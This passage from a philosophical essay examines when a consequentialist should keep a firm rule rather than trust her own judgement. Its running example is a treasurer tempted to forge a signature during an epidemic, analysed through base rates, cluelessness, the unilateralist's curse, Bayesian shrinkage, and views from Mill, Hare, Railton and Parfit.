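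The two policies differ only when she breaks the rule. She does so rightly in a share *p* × *h* of all decisions, and gains *g* each time. She does so wrongly in a share (1 − *p*) × *f*, and loses *L* each time. If she misses a true exception, she keeps the rule, which is what she would have done under the other policy, so missed exceptions make no difference to the comparison. Her judgement therefore does better than the rule only if

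*p* × *h* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *L*.

Dividing both sides by *p* × *f* × *g* gives

*h* / *f* > (*L* / *g*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

The left-hand side measures how well she can tell the two kinds of case apart. Someone who decided by tossing a coin would have a ratio of 1, because they would break the rule equally often in both. The right-hand side is the ratio she needs. It rises as the harm from a wrong breach grows relative to the gain from a right one, and as true exceptions become rarer.

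Moore's argument lacks a premise that the economist Ronald Heiner put forward while trying to answer a different question. Heiner (1983), in *The Origin of Predictable Behavior*, called it the reliability condition. An agent should have an action in their repertoire only if the expected gain from choosing it when it is right exceeds the expected loss from choosing it when it is wrong. Economists usually assumed that people choose the best available action, and defended the assumption on the grounds that it predicted behaviour well. Heiner replied that perfect optimisers would respond to every small change in their circumstances and would be extremely hard to predict. He argued that real people are predictable because they make mistakes, and so do better with a small number of regular responses.

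The mistakes come from what Heiner called the C–D gap, the difference between a person's competence at using information and the difficulty of the decision. Araki (1990), in *Reliability of Decision Making*, explains that standard decision theory assumes no such gap and so cannot analyse its effects. Heiner argues that as uncertainty grows, the best repertoire of actions gets smaller and leaves out some that would help under rare conditions. Forgery could be one of these. Even if it were the best thing to do in a few cases, and the treasurer could recognise most of them, she might still do better by never considering it.

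Heiner was explaining how people behave, and he pointed to habits that economists had treated as anomalies, such as the slow response of businesses to infrequent shocks. These habits are consistent with the condition, but they don't show that any particular rule satisfies it, since people can also keep a bad rule out of laziness or fear. To show that her rule satisfies it, the treasurer has to put in her own numbers.

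### The treasurer over a thousand decisions

Suppose a consequentialist makes 1,000 decisions, of which 1 per cent are true exceptions to her rule, and that breaking the rule wrongly does ten times as much harm as breaking it rightly does good. She judges rather well, recognising 90 per cent of the true exceptions and mistaking only 5 per cent of the other cases for exceptions.

| | Decisions | Times she breaks the rule | Result compared with keeping it |
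|---|---|---|---|
| True exceptions | 10 | 9 | gain of 9*g* |
| Ordinary cases | 990 | 49.5 | loss of 495*g* |

Following her judgement leaves her worse off by 486*g* than always keeping the rule. The most she could lose by always keeping the rule is 10*g*, the gain from the ten exceptions. Her hit rate is 18 times her false-alarm rate, but it would have to be more than 990 times (10 × 99) for her judgement to do better than the rule.

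Someone who recognises nine exceptions out of ten should still ignore her own judgement here, because ordinary cases outnumber exceptions even more heavily than in her log of small decisions. As a result, she is right in only about 15 per cent of the cases in which she decides to break the rule. If a mistake does ten times as much harm as a success does good, breaking the rule is worthwhile only if she is right more than 10 times out of 11, or about 91 per cent of the time.

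Getting better at spotting exceptions would hardly help. With a perfect hit rate she would gain 10*g* instead of 9*g* and still lose 495*g*. She would benefit far more from reducing false alarms. If her hit rate stayed the same but her false-alarm rate fell to 0.05 per cent, she would expect about half a wrong breach in 990 ordinary cases, a loss of 4.95*g*. Her net gain would be 4.05*g*, and her ratio would be 1,800. She would break even at a false-alarm rate of about 0.09 per cent, or one false alarm in every 1,100 ordinary cases.

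So whether "never break it" is sound advice depends on the person, even when the rule and the circumstances are the same. This seriously limits Moore's conclusion, which he recommends to everyone. But the treasurer would find it very hard to show that she was one of the people who should break the rule. To be 95 per cent confident that her false-alarm rate was below the break-even point, she would need about 3,300 ordinary cases without a false alarm, which would take about thirteen years at one case every working day. The evidence on hiring managers and bail judges gives her no reason to assume such a low rate without checking.

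She might do better if she broke the rule only when a colleague agreed. Suppose the colleague has the same hit and false-alarm rates, and that their errors are independent. The two would wrongly break the rule in 0.25 per cent of ordinary cases, which is still too often. If a third such person also had to agree, the figure would fall to about 0.01 per cent. The three would agree to break the rule in only 73 per cent of the true exceptions, but they would still do clearly better than always following it. However, colleagues who read the same papers and want the same outbreak to end will tend to make the same mistakes. If all three underestimate the chance of discovery for the same reason, the second and third opinions add almost nothing.

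These numbers also show a mistake in how Moore states his conclusion. He says we should keep the rule because, in any particular case, the probability that keeping it is useful is greater than the probability that we will correctly identify an exception. For the treasurer with the false-alarm rate of 0.05 per cent, keeping the rule is best in 99 per cent of all decisions, and when she judges that she should break it, she is right about 95 per cent of the time. Moore's comparison therefore favours keeping the rule, yet she gains by breaking it when she judges that she should. The 99 per cent covers all 1,000 decisions, including the many in which she had no thought of breaking the rule. Among the cases in which she judges that she should break it, keeping it is best in only about 5 per cent.

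Her log gives a less extreme result. Her hit rate was 80 per cent and her false-alarm rate 20 per cent, a ratio of 4. Since one entry in ten was a true exception, she needs a ratio of 9 if right and wrong breaches matter equally, so she would have done better to keep the rules. Using her judgement would be better only if a right breach gained more than two and a quarter times what a wrong one lost. That could easily be true of a reporting deadline, where a wrong breach might require only an apology, but it is much less likely to be true of forgery.

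### What the model leaves out

The calculation assumes that every right breach gains the same amount and every wrong breach loses the same amount. In practice the amounts vary, and a single case can outweigh all the others. If one of the treasurer's nine right breaches had gained 500*g*, she would have gained 508*g* in total and lost 495*g*, so she would have done better by using her judgement than by following the rule. *g* and *L* can be averages, but only over the cases in which she would actually break the rule, and a few rare disasters or rescues may largely determine those averages. She therefore has a reason to consider exceptions for very large gains, although a very large apparent gain may also be a sign of a very large error.

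The decisions also aren't independent. If the treasurer underestimates the chance of discovery once, she will probably do so again, so her mistakes will come in runs. This makes a short record less informative, because ten good results may all depend on one assumption that has yet to fail, but it doesn't in itself change her expected loss over 1,000 decisions. Other connections between decisions do change it. An auditor who finds one forged signature will look for more, so each wrong breach does more harm when there are others to find. And if Moore is right that approving of one breach makes the next one easier, her false-alarm rate will rise above 5 per cent. At 10 per cent, the loss in the ordinary cases would double to 990*g*.

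The treasurer also has to estimate *p*, the share of cases that are true exceptions. With her ratio of 18, and with a wrong breach still doing ten times as much harm as a right one does good, she should follow her judgement if *p* is more than about 36 per cent. She may be confident that it is well below that for forgery, but have little idea what it is for other rules. Even if she found no true exceptions in a hundred cases, *p* could still be as high as 3 per cent at the usual level of confidence. This analysis fits the limits that Moore sets to his own argument, because exceptions may be common for a rule that few people keep or that does little good.

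The value of *p* also depends on what counts as a case. Suppose the treasurer considers breaking the rule in only 100 of the 1,000 decisions, including all ten exceptions. If she counts only those 100, *p* rises to 10 per cent, which lowers the ratio she needs from 990 to 90. But her false-alarm rate also rises, from 5 to 55 per cent, because the same 49.5 wrong breaches now come out of 90 ordinary cases. Her ratio falls from 18 to about 1.6, so she still falls short of the ratio she needs by a factor of 55. She can use either count, provided that she takes both *p* and *f* from it. Taking *p* from the 100 cases and *f* from the 1,000 would make her look eleven times as reliable as she is.

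All of this assumes that the treasurer understands her situation and is unsure only of the numbers. Langlois (1998), in *Rule-following, expertise, and rationality*, criticises economists for treating uncertainty in this way. People can lack information about a problem they understand, but they can also fail to know what sort of problem they face. The treasurer may have misjudged the chance of discovery. She may also not have realised that the clinic cannot legally accept medicine bought with the gift, and a better estimate of that chance would not have corrected this mistake. A colleague who reviews her log with the same misunderstanding will also miss such mistakes, so the log will show a lower false-alarm rate than her true rate.

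## Choosing which acts to refuse and how firmly

The treasurer can misunderstand her situation as badly when she considers refusing to forge as when she considers forging. Donors might desert a charity that did nothing during an epidemic, or one of the patients who dies might have gone on to prevent the next outbreak. She can foresee such effects no better than those of a forgery. The symmetry objection is that her capacity for error therefore counts as much against refusing as against forging. This threatens any rule based on self-distrust, because errors that are equally likely to go either way give her no reason to prefer the rule.

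### Ignorance of the distant future

The philosopher James Lenman took this kind of worry much further in 2000 and used it against consequentialism as a whole. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* sets out his argument. Some acts affect which people come to exist, and these acts have vast consequences that nobody can trace. Many of the most important acts are of this kind, and a great many trivial acts help cause them. The consequences we can foresee are therefore "a drop in the ocean".

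In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, long enough to change which child a couple conceives. Everything that child does is then partly a result of the help. These effects don't fade over time, and they are very unlikely to cancel out. Suppose an act has 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value. The average size of the total, ignoring its sign, is about 80 units, and it grows with the number of effects. Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50 per cent confident that one act will turn out better than another.

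Expected value is different, for much the same reason Keynes gave against Moore. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does, so the two cancel. Lenman rejects the principle of indifference behind this argument because it can give contradictory answers. If someone is about to take a book of unknown colour from a shelf, the principle seems to make the probability that it is red both one half (red or not red) and one divided by the number of possible colours. Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted version of the principle. Doctors rely on a restricted version when they estimate the probability of a disease from a test result, and few people would give up that version.

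In other cases the reasons on the two sides don't match, so they don't cancel out. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. A charity that hands out bednets saves children from malaria, which probably also changes the size of the population. There are serious arguments both that this further effect is good and that it is bad, and no agreed way to weigh them. The treasurer may be in a similar position. Forgeries could make people less willing to give to charities for decades, but so could a reputation for letting patients die over a missing form.

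Greaves suggests that someone in this position should have a set of probability estimates instead of a single one. Some estimates will favour forging and others refusing. On the most permissive view that Greaves considers, an act is allowed unless some alternative does better on every estimate in the set, so the treasurer may either forge or refuse. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. If so, it is worse for both forging and refusing. The symmetry objection therefore succeeds against anyone who refuses only because the future is hard to predict. To answer it, the treasurer needs evidence that her errors are worse in one direction than in the other.

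### Why errors might count against acting

A bad record is evidence of this kind. If people who forged documents for good causes usually did more harm than they would have done by holding back, the treasurer should expect the same of herself. But the record also has to include officials who kept to the rules while people died, and those cases get less attention from prosecutors and newspapers.

Whether an act can be undone matters more than the size of the possible loss, at least where the agent can undo only one of the options. Size alone doesn't determine whether the treasurer should refuse, because expected value already counts large losses in full, and the patients who die if she refuses are also a large loss. She can't take back a forgery once she has used it, but if she refuses today, she can still forge the signature on Thursday, after the bank has answered her request for a loan.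 This is a reason to wait, but it gets weaker every day that the outbreak spreads.

In *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky describes "black swan bets", which sometimes go badly wrong for reasons the person making them never considered. Lies are bets of this kind, because a liar has to protect the lie from every fact and every method of inquiry that might expose it. An auditor, a new accounting system or a chance remark by the donor's lawyer could expose the forged signature. It is much harder to think of a surprise that would make the forgery more useful than the treasurer expected. Even if she can't say what she has overlooked, she has some reason to think that most of it counts against forging.

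A bias that pushes mostly one way would also answer the objection, but the treasurer has to check which way hers pushes. Her wish to stop the outbreak pushes her toward forging. But she could go to prison for forgery, and nobody will punish her for deaths from cholera, so fear might make refusing look better to her than it is. Bias is a stronger reason to refuse for a treasurer who would profit from the forgery.

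### The unilateralist's curse

A group can carry out too many harmful plans even if every member means well and is unbiased. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine scientists who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. When any member of a group can act alone, the decision falls to the person with the most favourable estimate of the plan, who has often overestimated its value the most. Unlike the optimizer's curse, which affects one person choosing among many plans, the unilateralist's curse affects many people considering the same plan.

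In Bostrom and colleagues' model, *N* people each estimate the value of a plan and carry it out if their estimate is positive. Their errors are independent and average zero. If *p* is the chance that one person mistakes a harmful plan for a good one, the chance that at least one person does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Suppose the plan's true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One person then has a 16 per cent chance of making the mistake. The chance that somebody carries out the plan is about 50 per cent with four people and 97 per cent with twenty.

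People can correct for this by requiring a higher estimate of a plan's value before they act. In another version of the model, good and bad plans are equally common, and both the true values and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. If only one person can act, that person should act on any positive estimate. If two people can, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, each should wait for an estimate above 1. Few people could work this out in practice, so Bostrom and colleagues also suggest deferring to existing laws and customs, or holding a vote among those able to act. Their slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". The treasurer does much the same when she refuses to forge but still believes that forging would probably save lives.

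It is less clear that the curse applies to her. If four colleagues could also have copied the donor's signature but each decided against it, her estimate is probably the most mistaken of the five. If nobody else has seen the letters, she isn't the most optimistic member of a group, so she has to rely on the other replies.

The curse is a reason to distrust any choice one person can impose against the judgement of the rest, so it can also count against refusing. If a plan needs everyone's agreement, the person with the lowest estimate of its value decides, and good plans fail too often. Suppose the charity could take out an emergency loan if all five trustees agreed, and four have agreed. The fifth, who objects to debt on principle, should be as suspicious of his own judgement as a lone forger should be of hers.

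Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether deference of this kind would have done more good than harm in the past. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises this admission. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that a vote that included outsiders might have favoured the leak. The second reply makes their principle rather flexible, since anyone determined to act alone can look for a wider group that would approve.

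### Which acts to refuse

An act is a good candidate for firm refusal if acts of its kind have usually turned out worse than refusing, even when the people who did them meant well. The case for firm refusal is stronger if people tend to judge such acts to be better than they are, if the unforeseen effects are likely to be bad, or if refusing leaves other ways to solve the problem.

The agent must also be able to recognise the act without calculating its outcome. The treasurer can tell whether she is signing somebody else's name without permission, so she can follow a rule against it. But a rule against "deceiving people when this does more harm than good" wouldn't protect her, because she would have to do the calculation she distrusts in order to apply it. Words like "improper" and "excessive" also weaken a rule, because someone who wants to break it will want to interpret them in a way that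 permits the act.

Forging a signature fits this description fairly well. Missing a reporting deadline is just as easy to recognise, but it seldom does much harm, so a rule of thumb is enough. Yudkowsky thinks the rule against self-deception has "tremendous force", because people who deceive themselves can't even guess how much it will harm them. His example is someone who finds a lump and prays instead of going to a doctor. But people often don't notice that they are deceiving themselves, so a firm rule would probably work better if it covered something easier to notice, such as throwing away a test result unread.

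### Alexander's search for a general test

In *What Deontological Bars?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander looked for a general test for deontological bars, which are firm rules limiting what people may do for the sake of good outcomes. His clearest example is the rule against assassinating elected leaders. Even a brilliant forecaster who could see that a particular killing would improve the government should remember that far more people think they are brilliant forecasters than are. Alexander wanted a test because of a dispute among people worried about AI. Some support the least irresponsible AI companies, others campaign for a pause, and each side suspects the other of violating a deontological bar.

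Alexander first considers acting as if everyone would follow the same rule. This forbids assassination, but it would also require Ukraine to abolish its army, since the world would be better if every country did so. He then tries a rule against being the first to break a norm that generally works. Ukraine could keep its army, because there is no working norm against armies. But the rule would also let him exaggerate a charity's merits on his blog, which he thinks he shouldn't do, because there is no working norm against mild misinformation online. His final version forbids whatever would be bad if everyone did it, except where the norm has broken down so badly that anyone who keeps it will lose to opponents who don't.

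The final version gives the answers Alexander wants about armies and blogs, though he can't say how many subscribers an honest blogger would have to lose before lying became acceptable. He tentatively concludes that neither side in the AI dispute is crossing a line. But he notices that his reasons for clearing people who support the better AI companies would also allow someone to become a concentration camp guard to be 90 per cent as brutal as the other guards.

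Alexander's tests depend on what other people do, or on what would happen if everyone did the same. A test based on self-distrust depends on how reliable the agent's own judgement is, and it handles some of his examples more easily. Ukraine needs no special exemption, because its judgement that it would be worse off without an army doesn't rest on a doubtful forecast. A blogger who exaggerates for a good cause has a stake in the result and may lose readers' trust, whatever other bloggers do. People who predict that they would be unusually gentle guards have good reason to doubt that prediction about themselves. But self-distrust doesn't fully explain this case, since many people would condemn taking the job even if the prediction were certain to come true.

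A reply to Alexander is that rules of this kind should refer to the actor's beliefs. Hardly anyone would object to supporting a company that used AI to help puppies. The supposed rule applies only to people who believe that the company they support may well cause a catastrophe, so critics can't use their own beliefs about the company to show that a supporter has broken the rule.

Some rules should clearly depend on what the agent believes. Someone who says something false in good faith isn't lying, and a treasurer who mistakenly thinks the donor has authorised her to sign isn't forging. She knows what she believes about the donor's permission without estimating any outcomes. But a rule against supporting companies that one believes are dangerous stops applying to people who have talked themselves out of that belief, and they may be the ones who need it most. A rule meant to guard against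 mistaken calculations can depend on the agent's beliefs about what she is doing, but not on her predictions of the results.

### Four degrees of firmness

The treasurer must also decide what, if anything, could justify breaking the rule.

| Kind of rule | What justifies a breach | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | Any estimated gain | Every false alarm leads to a breach |
| Presumption | An estimated gain above a threshold she has set beforehand | Some errors are large enough to pass the threshold |
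| Rule with a disaster exception | A disaster that she can prevent only by a breach | She sees disasters, or a lack of alternatives, too readily |
| Absolute refusal | Nothing | She misses every true exception |

Hooker favours a disaster exception, and warns against confusing it with a duty to produce the best outcome. A person must keep a promise even if breaking it would do slightly more good, unless keeping it would lead to disaster. Hooker's examples of disasters include a single death and long-lasting misery. The cholera outbreak easily qualifies, so the treasurer should forge the signature if nothing else would save the patients.

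An exception this wide covers many of the emergencies in which people are most tempted to break rules. The treasurer can make it safer by relying as little as possible on her own estimates. Anyone can confirm that there is an outbreak. Confirming that only a forgery would help is harder, but she can ask the bank for a loan, other charities for medicine, and the trustees whether they can release money from another fund. Their answers are better evidence than her feeling that she has no choice.

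### How large an apparent gain has to be

The right threshold for a presumption depends on how such breaches usually turn out and how far the agent's estimates tend to be wrong. Suppose the true values of breaches, counted in lives, are normally distributed with an average of −10 and a standard deviation of 5. About 1 in 44 is then a true exception. The treasurer's estimates are neither too high nor too low on average, but her errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20. The Bayesian adjustment gives her estimate a weight of

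5² / (5² + 20²) = 25/425 = 1/17.

So she should start at −10 and move one-seventeenth of the way towards her estimate. An estimate of +50 is 60 above the average, which makes the breach worth

−10 + 60/17 ≈ −6.5.

Her estimate of +23 for the forgery would be adjusted to about −8. Breaking the rule would be justified only if her estimate were above +160, the point at which the adjusted value reaches zero. That is more than eight standard deviations above her average estimate, so she would practically never break the rule. The threshold falls quickly as her judgement improves, because it depends on the square of the standard deviation of her errors. If that standard deviation were 10 instead of 20, the threshold would be +40, and an estimate of +50 would be adjusted to +2.

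If errors are normally distributed, some estimate is always high enough to justify a breach, because very large errors are so rare. Suppose instead that the treasurer's errors still have a standard deviation of 20 but follow a fat-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are much more common (Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom). The adjusted values change as follows.

| Her estimate | Adjusted value, normal errors | Adjusted value, fat-tailed errors |
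|---|---|---|
| +10 | −8.8 | −7.6 |
| +50 | −6.5 | −8.5 |
| +160 | 0 | −9.4 |
| +1,000 | +49 | −9.9 |

With fat-tailed errors, the adjusted value peaks at about −7.5. After that, it falls as the estimate rises, because a growing share of the estimate is probably error. An estimate of +1,000 gives her almost no information about the breach, so she should expect it to do about as much harm as an average breach.

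Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result. They were studying AI models trained on an imperfect measure of quality, but the mathematics applies to any estimate made up of a true value and an independent error. The proof concerns the average true value of the cases whose estimates exceed a threshold, as that threshold rises without limit. If the errors have fat tails and the true values have sufficiently thinner ones, this average returns to the average for all cases. If the errors have very thin tails, as normal errors do, and the true values have no upper limit, it grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues caution that errors and true values don't seem to be independent in practice.

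Statisticians have known about similar effects for decades. O’Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review fifty years of work on what to conclude when two sources of information disagree. Models based on normal distributions typically produce a compromise, while models with fat tails typically give more weight to one source and wholly or partly discount the other as the disagreement becomes extreme. *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (2022) applies a related idea to company sales. In its model, temporary shocks to sales have fat tails, so a company whose sales have grown enormously this year is unlikely to see another large rise next year.

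If the true values have fatter tails than the errors, however, an enormous estimate probably indicates an enormous gain. Epidemics and wars sometimes kill millions, so a few breaches might save that many people. The treasurer can't learn from her log which tail is fatter, because extreme cases are too rare, but she can check how she arrived at a large estimate. If she counted the patients in a district, she can't be wrong by more than the district's population. But if she multiplied a tiny probability by a huge number of deaths, a bad guess about the probability could make the answer a hundred times too high. A very high threshold wouldn't protect her from such errors, because estimates inflated in this way are the most likely to pass it.

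### The sinking of the *Hydro*

Yudkowsky considers a real case from the Second World War. Germany needed deuterium for its nuclear research, and a shipment from a captured plant in Norway was on board a civilian ferry, the *Hydro*. Knut Haukelid and three others crept aboard to sabotage it. When a watchman found them, Haukelid said they were hiding from the Gestapo, and the watchman let them stay. Haukelid thought about warning him but decided a warning might endanger the mission. The ferry sank, killing eighteen people.

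Yudkowsky proposes a rule against ever murdering an innocent person who has helped you, even if it is the right thing to do, because you are far more likely to have made a mistake. Yet he "can't say a word against" what Haukelid did, although he thinks Germany very likely wouldn't have built a bomb anyway. He also doubts that he could endorse rules that apply regardless of what a person knows.

An absolute rule would have forbidden sinking the ferry, while a rule of thumb would have allowed it once the expected number of lives saved exceeded the eighteen lost. If a German bomb would have killed 100,000 people, the sinking only had to reduce the chance of a bomb by more than about 1 in 5,600 to meet that condition. With a reduction of 1 percentage point, the estimated net gain is 982 lives, enough to override most presumptions. But this estimate is a guessed probability multiplied by an enormous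 loss, so it could be far too high. If Yudkowsky is right about the German programme, the true reduction may have been close to zero.

A disaster exception relies less on that figure, since many people besides Haukelid could see that a German bomb would be a disaster. But it still matters how much evidence the exception requires. The sinking was justified if a serious threat is enough, but it may not have been if Haukelid also needed good evidence that Germany would get a bomb unless he sank the ferry. Even if the ferry had to sink, not warning the watchman needed a further justification, because a quiet warning might not have put the mission at risk.

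The treasurer has a little more time than Haukelid, who had to decide before the ferry crossed the lake, and she has several other people to ask. If she adopts Hooker's exception, she can't appeal to it until the bank, the other charities and the trustees have all turned her down.

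## Using the rules only as a way of deciding

Suppose the treasurer adopts a rule against forging signatures, with an exception for disasters that nothing else would prevent. The bank will answer her request for a loan on Thursday, so the exception doesn't apply yet. She refuses to forge today even though she calculates that forging would do more good. If she is an act-consequentialist, she can't say that the rule makes forging wrong, because on her view only outcomes do that. But she can say that the rule is part of her decision procedure. People who keep such a rule do more good over their lives than people who calculate in each case, so she has reason to be someone who keeps it. Utilitarians have given versions of this answer since the nineteenth century, but they disagree about how firmly she should keep the rule.

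### From Mill to Railton

John Stuart Mill gave an early version in *Utilitarianism* (1861). Critics had complained that nobody has time, before acting, to work out what will produce the most happiness. Mill answered that people had already spent the whole of human history learning what murder, theft and lying usually lead to. He called the rules that sum up this experience secondary principles, and compared them to the almanac sailors take to sea, in which the astronomical calculations are already done. He thought people needed to consult the principle of happiness itself only when two secondary principles conflicted.

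Mill's argument gives the treasurer far more evidence against forgery than her own log could. But an almanac is useful because it saves work, and a sailor who found a mistake in it would correct it. Mill came closer to defending a firm rule in a passage from *A System of Logic* that Ord quotes in *How to be a consequentialist about everything* (2008). He wrote that individuals should put nobility of character before the pursuit of happiness, their own or other people's, when the two conflict, because enough people with such characters would do more than anything else to make human life happy.

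Henry Sidgwick pointed out that happiness can be the standard without being everyone's motive. If people produce more happiness when they often act from motives other than universal benevolence, a utilitarian should prefer those motives. In *Methods of Ethics*, he imagines a utilitarian who thinks it right to lie about how he voted in a secret ballot, because the lie will only make people distrust what others say about their votes, and the secret ballot is meant to have that effect. If this is a good reason for one voter, it is a good reason for all of them, so he has found a more complicated rule rather than an exemption for himself. The treasurer could likewise ask whether she would want every treasurer to forge signatures when there is an epidemic and the donor is away.

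R. M. Hare, in *Moral Thinking* (1981), divided moral thinking into two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles that their upbringing has made second nature. At the critical level, they consider the facts impartially and work out which principles would be best to have, or what to do when their principles conflict. Human beings need both levels and have to judge when to use each, unlike an "archangel" with unlimited knowledge and no bias, who would need only the critical one. Hare's division explains why the treasurer should do her critical thinking about forgery in a quiet month, when she isn't worrying about patients. It is less helpful if she thinks the outbreak is the sort of unusual case that calls for critical thinking, since the same bias that favours forging will also favour switching levels.

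Peter Railton went furthest in defending firm commitments. *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (Railton, 1984) separates subjective consequentialism, on which people should always try to work out which act would do most good, from objective consequentialism, on which the right act is the one that would in fact do most good. His sophisticated consequentialist accepts the objective view and decides in whatever way leads to the best life by that standard, which often means not calculating. For example, a timid employee may know that he will lose his nerve if he thinks about whether to ask for a raise, and a tightrope walker should not reflect on the value of concentrating.

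Railton's main example is Juan, who usually sees his wife Linda every other week. One week she seems depressed, and he makes an extra trip. The fare would have helped Oxfam dig a well in a drought-stricken village, and Juan knows that this would have done more good, even after counting Linda's unhappiness and his own guilt. Railton says the trip is wrong. But if Juan had a character that would have kept him at home, he would be less devoted to Linda, and he might become cynical and self-centred and do less good over his life. So Juan should have a character that sometimes leads him to knowingly do what is worse.

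Railton refuses to change the standard so that an act is right if it comes from the best character a person could have. He does allow that a single exceptional act might not be right if it would completely destroy a valuable disposition. The treasurer can count such damage against forging. But if one forgery would leave her honesty more or less intact, it is still right by Railton's standard in a true exception.

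### The employee who left early

The stakes are much smaller in Hooker's example of an employee whose boss asks whether she left early yesterday, but the rule and the standard still conflict. Hooker gives no figures, so suppose that telling the truth would reduce well-being by 10 units through annoyance and tension. A lie would do no harm if it stayed hidden, but it has a 1 per cent chance of coming out, which would reduce well-being by 200 units. The expected loss from lying is 2 units, so lying is better by 8. No disaster is at stake, so her rule requires her to tell the truth, and she does. She has acted wrongly by the expected-value standard, and also by the actual-outcome standard if the lie would have stayed hidden.

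The two standards differ if the chance of discovery is more than 5 per cent. Telling the truth then has the higher expected value, but on the actual-outcome standard it is still wrong whenever the lie would have gone undetected. Hooker therefore expects the rule to conflict less often with the expected-value standard, since people caught lying usually lose much trust.

The rule could still be the best procedure. Suppose that she faces twenty such questions and puts the chance of discovery at 1 per cent each time. In fifteen cases she is right, and lying is better than telling the truth by 8. In the other five the chance is really 20 per cent, so the expected harm from lying is 40, which is worse than the truth by 30. If she lied every time, she would gain 15 × 8 = 120 and lose 5 × 30 = 150. She does better to tell the truth every time, even though it is the wrong act in fifteen of the twenty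 cases. She should lie in those fifteen if she could recognise them, but all twenty look the same to her.

The best decision procedure needn't be the one that selects the right act most often. Hooker compares a procedure that leads to 990 of the best possible acts and 10 disasters with one that leads to 1,000 acts, each slightly worse than the best. The second never selects the right act, but it may well do more good. A consequentialist could rank procedures by how often they select right acts, but Hooker thinks ranking them by the good they do is truer to the theory, and most act-consequentialists rank them by the good they do.

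### Acting wrongly without blame

It would be odd to blame the employee for following the procedure her own theory recommends. Parfit (1984) argues in *Reasons and Persons* that consequentialists needn't blame her. He imagines Clare, a consequentialist who could save either her own child or several strangers. She saves her child because she loves him, although she believes the strangers' deaths are a much worse outcome. She has acted wrongly by her own standard. But it would have been wrong for her to rid herself of this love, because people who love their children generally do more good than people who care only about doing good. Parfit calls her act "blameless wrongdoing".

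The argument depends on facts about human psychology. It would be better if parents' love stopped whenever more lives were at stake elsewhere, but nobody can control their love that precisely. Clare also couldn't have lost her love in time to save the strangers, because that would have taken years. Parfit adds that blaming her would do no good, since blame works mainly by changing people's motives and nobody should want Clare's to change. She shouldn't feel remorse or resolve to act differently next time.

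In another of Parfit's cases, Clare refuses to kill someone although she correctly believes that killing him would make the outcome better. She is strongly disposed not to kill, and it would be wrong for her to lose this disposition. Her case is closer to the treasurer's refusal, but it differs in two ways. Clare knows that her refusal has the worse outcome, while the treasurer has only figures that indicate this, and she doubts them. Clare also finds it very hard to act otherwise. If the treasurer could forge a signature as easily as write her own, Parfit's argument would give her a weaker excuse, because she could have done the better act without a change in her character.

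Parfit argues that an act can be wrong even if it comes from a disposition that the agent ought to have. In his case "My Moral Corruption", a criminal threatens to kill a man's children unless he lets himself be filmed in an obscene act. The man agrees, as he should. The criminal then uses the film to blackmail him, and to save his career the man helps with minor crimes. If he gave up his career to escape the blackmail, the criminal's gang would kill the children, so he ought to remain disposed to help. But if he refused to help, he would lose only his career. So he acts wrongly each time he helps, even though he ought to keep the disposition that leads him to do it.

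This case is also a problem for Parfit's account of blame. If Clare is blameless because it would be wrong for her to lose her motive, the blackmailed man seems blameless too, which is hard to accept. One possible difference is that the treasurer's disposition is worth having because the refusals it leads to usually do good, which gives her a better excuse. The blackmailed man's disposition is worth having only because of the threat to his children, and the crimes it leads him to commit do no good.

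### What "wrong" means to the person choosing

In ordinary life, someone who learns that an act would be wrong has a reason not to do it. The act-consequentialist weakens this connection. He may tell the employee that telling the truth is wrong, that she should still use a procedure that selects it, and that she won't deserve blame. It isn't obvious what she then learns from being told that it is wrong.

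On the actual-outcome standard, she may have learned nothing she can use. Bergström argues that a person ought to do an act only if they can do it and know how. Nobody knows how to produce the best outcome, so he concludes that nobody ought to produce it just because it is best. He therefore prefers some form of subjective consequentialism.

Railton uses "wrong" in a weaker sense than most people do. An act-consequentialist who says that Juan's trip is not right means only that Juan could have done something better, and can still think well of the trip and of Juan. Similarly, an investor can say that another fund would have earned more without implying that she should have known better or should change her method.

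Such a report can still matter when people review their rules. Suppose the treasurer learns in the spring that nobody would have discovered the forgery, and that forty people died whom it would have saved. On the actual-outcome standard, her refusal was wrong. This gives her a reason to regret it, but one bad result doesn't show that she should forge next time. If she found the same thing after several epidemics, she should think about changing the rule or, better still, ask donors in advance to allow emergency transfers. So the standard is useful mainly before and after the decision. When she decides, she has to rely on the rule without knowing whether the act it requires is right.

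### Choosing a procedure by its outcomes

Parfit and Railton both accept that people often do badly when they choose acts for their outcomes, and both think that dispositions or ways of deciding can be assessed by their outcomes instead. Eric Wiland objects that the same problem arises there too. In *On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* (2008), he argues against Parfit that the difficulty comes from the nature of choosing itself and has little to do with what people choose. In *The Limits of Maximization* (2010), he extends the objection to decision procedures. Indirect consequentialists treat procedures just as direct consequentialists treat acts, he argues, so whatever prevents direct consequentialists from acting as well as they can will also prevent indirect consequentialists from deciding as well as they can. Wiland concludes that consequentialism is self-defeating.

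The treasurer could run into this problem if she listed ten possible rules about signatures and adopted the one with the highest estimated value. The optimizer's curse would then apply to her estimate for that rule, just as it did to her estimate for the best of ten schemes. If she chose the rule during the outbreak, she might well conclude that the best rule allows forgery in epidemics.

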